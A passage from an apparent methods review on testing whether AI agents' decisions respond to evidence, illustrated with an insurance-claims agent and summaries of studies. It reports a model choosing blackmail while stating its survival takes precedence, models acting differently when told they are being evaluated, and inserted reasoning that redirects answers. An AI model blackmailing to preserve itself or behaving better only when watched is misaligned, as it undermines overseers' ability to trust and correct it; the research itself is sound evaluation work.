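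Sentences from the researchers, other models, or the same model in another context usually had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Macar and colleagues also let the model continue from the same point many times and chose a continuation with the intended meaning. Sentences chosen this way had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

The immediate reactions differed less. In the blackmail scenario, the plan changed right after 65% of the handwritten sentences and 67% of the model's own. This suggests that the model often responded at first to a handwritten sentence and later returned to its earlier plan, as the agent in *Project Ariadne* did.

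A model has no record of who wrote the text before it, so the same sentence would have the same effect whoever wrote it. The difference in effect between the model's own sentences and handwritten ones must come from their content and how well they fit the context. A doubt written by the model may refer to details of its current plan, while a handwritten one may be generic. The small effect of a handwritten sentence is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning doesn't matter.

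Macar and colleagues also removed sentences from the reasoning. Because a model may restate a removed idea a few lines later, they kept resampling until the idea stayed absent. Removing stated reasons about survival, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, while removing its planning statements had a larger effect. They caution that this does not settle whether the models were trying to preserve themselves, since a motive could affect the decision without appearing in the text.

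### When an inserted error gives an instruction

In some experiments, edits to the reasoning have very large effects. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a driving model that receives camera images, writes its reasoning and then chooses a direction. They either reversed the directions in the reasoning or replaced all of it with unrelated text.

| Reasoning text | Score for direction (F1) | Average error in planned path |
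|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 72.14% | 1.83 m |
| Unrelated text | 11.84% | 2.00 m |
| Own text with directions reversed | 16.80% | 1.88 m |
| No reasoning | 73.49% | 1.82 m |

The model's choice of direction clearly depends on its reasoning text, so the reasoning was not "theater" for that decision. The planned path, a separate task, hardly changed. A version of the model without reasoning chose directions slightly better, so the text could make the decision worse but did not normally improve it. Reasoning that contains "turn left" also nearly states the answer, and the model may have copied it.

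Lin and colleagues got the best result, 74.50%, from a version that chose the direction first and explained it afterwards. Such an explanation cannot have influenced the choice, but it could still describe the choice accurately. Only changes to the camera image could test whether it does, because editing the explanation cannot affect a choice already made.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, acknowledge that the error they inserted was partly an instruction. Their prompt helps a model deal with false retrieved passages by having it compare the passage with its own knowledge before answering. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 78.1% of questions correctly. They then inserted "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" into its reasoning, and accuracy fell to 28.0%. They report the fall as a share of the original accuracy:

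(78.1 − 28.0) / 78.1 ≈ 64.1%

The inserted sentence contains a false statement, that there is no conflict, and an instruction to follow the passage. Gemini got 63.0% right with an ordinary prompt and no such reasoning. The insertion therefore did much more than cancel the benefit of the comparison, which suggests that the model followed the instruction.

The same insertion changed the accuracy of three Claude models by only −7% to +3% of its original value, although the comparison prompt had improved it by 2.2 to 4.6 percentage points. Chen and colleagues say this is consistent with the reasoning having no effect on the answers, but does not prove it. The Claude models may instead have noticed that the inserted sentence was false, an ambiguity also present in *Project Ariadne*.

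Chen and colleagues propose inserting a factual error that contains no instruction. In the insurance case, the tester would add "The invoice dates the damage to 10 January 2026" to the agent's notes in some runs and "I should deny this claim" in others. If only the second sentence produces denials, the agent follows conclusions in its notes but doesn't rely on the notes for the date. A third set of runs, with the correct December date added in the same place, would show how much the interruption alone affects the agent's decisions.

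## Which causal claims a result supports

If moving the damage date to 10 January 2026 lowers the approval rate on one claim file from 90% to 15%, that is good evidence that the date matters in that file. The insurer would need more evidence to conclude that the agent checks whether the policy was in force, or that it will still do so next month. The table lists the causal claims roughly from weakest to strongest.

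| Claim | In the insurance case | What it needs beyond a measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| The edit changed this output | The new date lowered approvals of this file, with this model, prompt and set of tools | Enough runs to rule out ordinary variation |
| Such edits change outputs on average | Late dates lower approvals across the insurer's claims | The same kind of edit on a random sample of claims |
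| The agent responded to what the item means | It denied the claim because the damage came after the cover ended | Placebo edits, other wordings, and edits on which rival explanations disagree |
| The item was the reason for this decision | The late date led to this denial, and the unclear photographs did not | Tests of the other possible grounds in the same file |
| A given internal process produced the response | Certain components of the model compare the two dates | Interventions inside the model, with their own controls |
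| The same will happen in use | The agent will deny late claims next month | Tests on realistic claims, in the working set-up, with the current model |

The order is only approximate. For example, an insurer can predict how the agent will treat next month's claims without knowing anything about its internal components.

The third and fourth claims are easy to confuse. An agent may compare dates correctly in general and still deny a particular January claim because the photographs are unclear. To check whether the date mattered, the tester can change it back to December in that file. If the agent then approves the claim, the denial depended on the date. If it still denies the claim, the tester also has to replace the photographs, because either problem alone may have been enough. "Reason" here means only that the decision depended on the damage coming too late, not that the agent weighed that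 fact as a person would.

### Two agents that respond alike

One agent compares the damage date with the policy's expiry date, and another denies any claim dated 2026. Both approve the original file and deny the edited one, so the date edit can't show which rule an agent uses. The difference matters to the insurer because the second agent would deny every valid 2026 claim from customers who renewed their policies.

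Moving the expiry date to 31 December 2026 distinguishes the two agents. The policy now covers the January damage, so the first agent approves the claim, but the second still denies it.

But a third agent, which compares only the years of the two dates, also approves this file. The fourth file in the table distinguishes the first agent from the other two.

| Damage | Policy expires | Compares the dates | Denies any 2026 claim | Compares only the years |
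|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2025 | 31 December 2025 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 10 January 2026 | 31 December 2025 | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| 10 January 2026 | 31 December 2026 | Approve | Deny | Approve |
| 20 December 2025 | 30 November 2025 | Deny | Approve | Approve |

More edits would rule out more explanations, but some would always remain. Suppose claim files differ in ten yes-or-no features, which makes 1,024 possible files. There are then 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for approving or denying each file, and testing four files leaves 2¹⁰²⁰ rules that fit the results. Nearly all of these are implausible, such as a rule that compares dates correctly except when the car is green. A tester can reasonably set those aside as implausible, but they fit the four results as well as the plausible rules do.

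It therefore helps to write down the plausible rivals before choosing the edits, and then to pick edits on which they disagree. Repeating an edit on which they agree is useless. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, make this precise with a lower limit on the number of trials. Suppose that on the file with the 2026 expiry date, the agent that compares dates would approve 90% of the time and the agent that denies 2026 claims would approve 15% of the time (invented figures). If the first explanation is true, each run provides on average

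D = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.15) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.85) ≈ 1.40

units of evidence against the second. A test that wrongly rejects the second explanation at most 5% of the time, and is sure to reject it eventually when the first is true, needs on average at least

ln(1 / 0.05) / D ≈ 2.1

runs. Practical tests need several times this minimum, but that is still few. On the January file with the old expiry date, both agents approve 15% of the time, so D is zero and no number of runs is enough.

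### Same outputs, different process

Two agents could also make the same decision on every possible file and differ only in how they reach it. One might compare the dates as it reads the invoice, and the other only when it writes the decision. A tester who records only the decision could not tell them apart by editing the file.

He, Wu and colleagues built a pair of small networks with this property. In one, four noisy units all take input from one another. In the other, the signal passes along a chain in a single direction. If a researcher sets the input and reads the output two steps later, the output probabilities are the same in both networks. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them, giving odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right network after about 17 trials. Recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials. The outputs match only at that delay, so a different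 measurement of the output might also have distinguished the networks.

Trained networks can differ in the same way. He, Wu and colleagues trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100% accurate. To find the units that carried the running answer, the researchers replaced the activations of some units with those from a different sequence and checked whether the output changed to match. Two units were enough in ten networks, while nineteen networks needed three and one needed four.

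They used the same method on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, but replaced the activations of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Before each test, they registered a claim that some set of heads, no larger than a stated number, was enough to carry the answer. They confirmed 220 of the 223 claims. Three models from one family recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but one needed exactly two heads and the others exactly three.

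A researcher could copy the insurance agent's activations from a run on the January file into a run on the December file. If the agent then denied the December claim, the copied activations would contain something that can cause a denial. That could be the date, the comparison or the decision itself, so this result would also have more than one possible explanation.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found rival explanations like these in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Several different circuits reproduced a network's behavior without error, and a single circuit had more than one valid interpretation. Several incompatible algorithms also matched the network's computation perfectly under the usual test. Looking inside a model rules out some explanations that editing the evidence can't, but more than one may still remain.

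### Placebos inside the model

An intervention on activations also needs something like a placebo edit. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes one for each of the usual kinds of internal evidence.

The experiment used multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three main models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards to explain the answer, three of the four models mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the models still use the cue when generating the explanation. The text of the explanations isn't enough to determine this, because a model that doesn't mention the cue may still be using it or may be constructing the explanation from the answer alone.

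| Internal evidence | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the cue's effect | They matter for producing any text | Similar components chosen at random |
| Activations copied from the answering step change the explaining step | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue |
| A direction in the activations reveals the cue, and erasing it changes the explaining step | The fitting method finds directions that have an effect regardless of the cue | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels |

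A *direction* here is a pattern across the activations that a researcher can measure, remove or replace.

A control can change the conclusion drawn from the second kind of evidence. Copying activations from a run with the same cue moved the model's output by 0.194 on the study's scale, which would look like a clear result by itself. But copying activations from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from copying activations, regardless of the cue.

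For the third kind, the largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B. A direction in its activations revealed the cue very accurately (R² = 0.95). Erasing it moved the output by 0.28% of what actually changing the cue would do. That is tiny, but it was larger than the effect of a random direction with similar statistical properties. The direction fitted to scrambled labels, however, reproduced 61% to 76% of it. Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance that the ratio

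|effect of the control direction| / |effect of the cue direction|

had to be convincingly below 0.5, so the result failed.

This control may be too strict. The scrambled direction comes from the same activation differences as the real one, and changing the cue produced those differences, so the scrambled direction may still carry some information about the cue, though not which option the cue named. Eftekharizadeh also found that scrambling changes the structure of the data in other ways, and calls the comparison a stress test rather than a clean isolation of the cue.

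A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one of the tests. But the edit along its cue direction was nearly three times as large as the one along the scrambled direction, so edit size could explain the difference. The cue also changed in two ways at once, since it named a different option and no longer agreed with the answer the model had to explain.

Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, a failed control means only that the claim is "not established" for that intervention, at that place in the model and at that strength. The explaining step may still use the cue through another route. Likewise, if a researcher edits one set of the insurance agent's activations and the decision stays the same, the date may still affect the decision through another set.

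### From five documents to forty-five

A test usually covers far fewer cases than the agent will handle in use, and its inputs are often much shorter. Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, checked whether results from a small test hold in a larger one.

The evidence was a pool of 100 short posts about remote work, some in favor of offices, some in favor of remote work and some neutral. A language model wrote all of them. After reading a selection, an agent made decisions such as whether a company should require office attendance. Each decision had three options, scored 0 for the office option, 1 for a hybrid and 2 for the remote option. The effect is

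Δ = average score after office-leaning posts − average score after remote-leaning posts

so an agent that follows the posts gets a negative number, which can't go below −2.

Usman first tested whether the balance of opinion in the posts or their order affected the decision. When Llama 3.2-3B read 50 posts, changing which side most of them supported moved 34 of 50 decisions from remote work to a hybrid, an effect of −0.68. Reordering one balanced set of 50 posts had an effect of −0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0. The model responded to the composition of the posts, but a small effect of order remains possible because Usman did not run an equivalence test. Gemma 4-e4b chose the hybrid in all 300 trials, so neither change affected it.

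In the main experiment, agents read either five posts that all leaned one way, or 45 different posts, of which 35 leaned that way and ten were neutral. Usman used the effect of the five posts as the prediction for the effect of the 45. The final test covered six decisions for each of three model families whose results had not influenced the design, giving 18 model-decision pairs.

The two sets of effects had a rank correlation of 0.855. The average prediction error was 0.167, compared with 0.436 for always predicting no effect. Some decisions might be easier to influence in every model, so Usman also tried predicting each effect from the average for that decision in four other model families. The average error of those predictions was 0.369, which suggests that the five-post test had measured something about how each model handled each decision.

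In 13 of the 18 pairs, the 45 posts had an effect of at least 0.20 in either direction, and the five-post test got the direction right in 12 of those 13. The test was worse at identifying models that were not susceptible. Usman flagged a pair as susceptible if five posts had an effect of at least 0.20.

| | 45 posts: effect of at least 0.20 | 45 posts: smaller effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the five-post test | 9 | 0 |
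| Not flagged | 4 | 5 |

Every flagged pair was susceptible, but so were four of the nine unflagged pairs. A developer who treated the unflagged pairs as safe would have been wrong almost half the time. The perfect record for flagged pairs also slightly overstates the test's accuracy, because in one of them the five posts and the 45 posts moved the decision in opposite directions, by +0.20 and −0.30.

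| Model and decision | Five posts | 45 posts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4, work policy | −0.95 | −1.00 | Correctly flagged |
| LFM2.5, office investment | +0.20 | −0.30 | Flagged, wrong direction |
| LFM2.5, exceptions to the policy | +0.05 | +0.20 | Missed |
| Apertus, where to hire | −0.15 | −0.30 | Missed |
| Apertus, judging performance | +0.05 | +0.35 | Missed |
| Apertus, team design | −0.05 | −0.35 | Missed |

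Each figure comes from only 20 pairs of runs, so chance may explain a miss close to the threshold, such as LFM2.5's decision about exceptions. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the last two misses. Apertus's decision about how to judge performance also shifted in the opposite direction to the posts, which an average over all six decisions would have hidden.

### Other settings and other agents

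In the main experiment, the agents read the posts in batches, as on a social feed, and reacted to each one. Usman also gave seven models the same 45 posts as a single set of retrieved documents, which is closer to the way many agents receive evidence. Models that responded strongly to the feed also tended to respond strongly to the documents (correlation 0.750, p = 0.033).

It is unclear whether the five-post test predicts the response to retrieved documents. The correlation was fairly high (0.631), but with only seven models it could be due to chance (p = 0.071). A developer whose agent works from retrieved documents therefore has reason to run the short test on retrieved documents too.

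Usman also tested three tiers of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. Here the short test ranked the effects well but greatly overstated their size. For example, Luna's decision about where to hire moved by 0.75 after five posts but by only 0.20 after 45. The rank correlation across the 18 tier-decision pairs was 0.951, but none of the effects of 45 posts was significant after correction for 18 tests.

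These null results don't establish that the Codex agents resist one-sided evidence. The largest effects, −0.40 for the decisions by Sol and Luna about judging performance, had 95% intervals that excluded zero before the correction. Part of the drop may come from the ten neutral posts, which only the long selection contained. The set-up also differed from the one for the other models, because Codex gave all six decisions in one response, at low reasoning effort and without tools. Usman could not separate the effects of the model from those of the software around it.

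The study covers only one subject, and a model wrote all of the evidence. No human checked whether the posts for each side were equally persuasive. The study is good evidence that, at least within a single subject, a short test can help decide which combinations of model and task to examine more closely. It gives little reason to expect that a test on posts about remote work would predict how an agent treats invoices.

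The insurer has the same problem on a smaller scale. Results from editing typed invoices for collision damage may not hold for handwritten invoices or hail damage. The tester should draw the files at random from real claims and report results separately for types of claim that might give different results.

### When the model changes

Even with a perfect sample of claims, a test result applies only to the model tested. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two sets of tests run on ChatGPT-5 through its API, about two months apart. In August, undesirable behaviors such as excessive agreement with the user outweighed desirable ones by about ten to one. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed.

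The August figures came from the original results of another benchmark, so the two sets of tests may have differed in other ways. But results for an older model, ChatGPT-4o, were about the same in both sets, so a change in the tests is a less likely explanation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that both sets used the same model name.

A change in output from one day to the next is harder to interpret. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual check in which database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change in the provider's infrastructure was the cause, but a single failure could also be ordinary run-to-run variation.

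Ideally, a developer would test only the cases an update is likely to affect. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single signal that identifies these cases across updates. Usman recommends repeating the short test after any change to the model, the prompt or the surrounding software.

A few runs can be enough for this when the original effect was large. If an update raised the approval rate on the January file from 15% to 60%, 20 runs would give about 12 approvals instead of three. The insurer can run this check on a fixed set of files every week and repeat the full test if the rates move. If the provider offers a dated version of the model that doesn't change, using it removes one possible cause of shifts in the rates.

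### Agents that recognize a test

An agent may also behave differently because it recognizes the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed-source families, the newest model tested did best, so later models may well do better.

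Models recognize tests partly by their benchmark format. When *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) varied the format separately from the context, the best open model scored only 0.622 and several others fell to about chance. A test file that looks exactly like a real claim should therefore be harder to recognize as a test, at least for open models.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their scores measure the ability to recognize a test when asked. They don't show whether a model considers that it might be in a test during ordinary work, or acts differently when it suspects one. The evidence on these questions is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behavior changed little when they mentioned being tested, and Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models.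 But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

The most relevant experiment for a sensitivity test is in *Value Leakage*, by Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026). They asked models for accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. In one arm, the user added that an estimate above a certain threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause, and one below it a donation to a bad cause. In the other arm, the researchers swapped the causes. The donation has no bearing on the number of spots, but most models gave estimates that favored the good cause.

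Betley and colleagues then added a sentence telling the model that the prompt was part of an evaluation of its behavior. This made the effect smaller for almost all the models they tried. It nearly eliminated the effect for Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed it for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One reason may be that no real donation is at stake in an evaluation. Models may also just behave more carefully when told that someone is watching. Either way, a tester who relied on the runs with that sentence would have concluded that Claude Opus 4.7 was almost unbiased.

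The main experiment used no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model). Adding the one that Anthropic publishes for its chat product reduced the effect by more than half for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so a test without it would have exaggerated the problem for that product's users.

In the insurance case, the edit itself can be a sign that the file is part of a test. If only the January file contains an odd date, the agent may respond to that sign in one arm and not the other, and the measured effect will include that response.

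The tester can repeat both arms with an added line saying that the file is a test. A large change in the effect suggests that recognizing a test alters how the agent responds to the evidence. If the effect doesn't change, the agent may respond the same way whether or not it recognizes a test, or it may have already recognized this one.

The insurer can also check the test result against real claims. Suppose 200 of its next 10,000 claims are for damage that occurred after the policy expired. If the agent approves 15% of such claims, as it did in the test, it will wrongly approve about 30 of them. Staff can review all 200 and count the wrong approvals. Real late claims differ from edited ones in many ways, so the count may differ somewhat from 30, but a count of 80 would strongly suggest that the test did not represent the agent's ordinary work.
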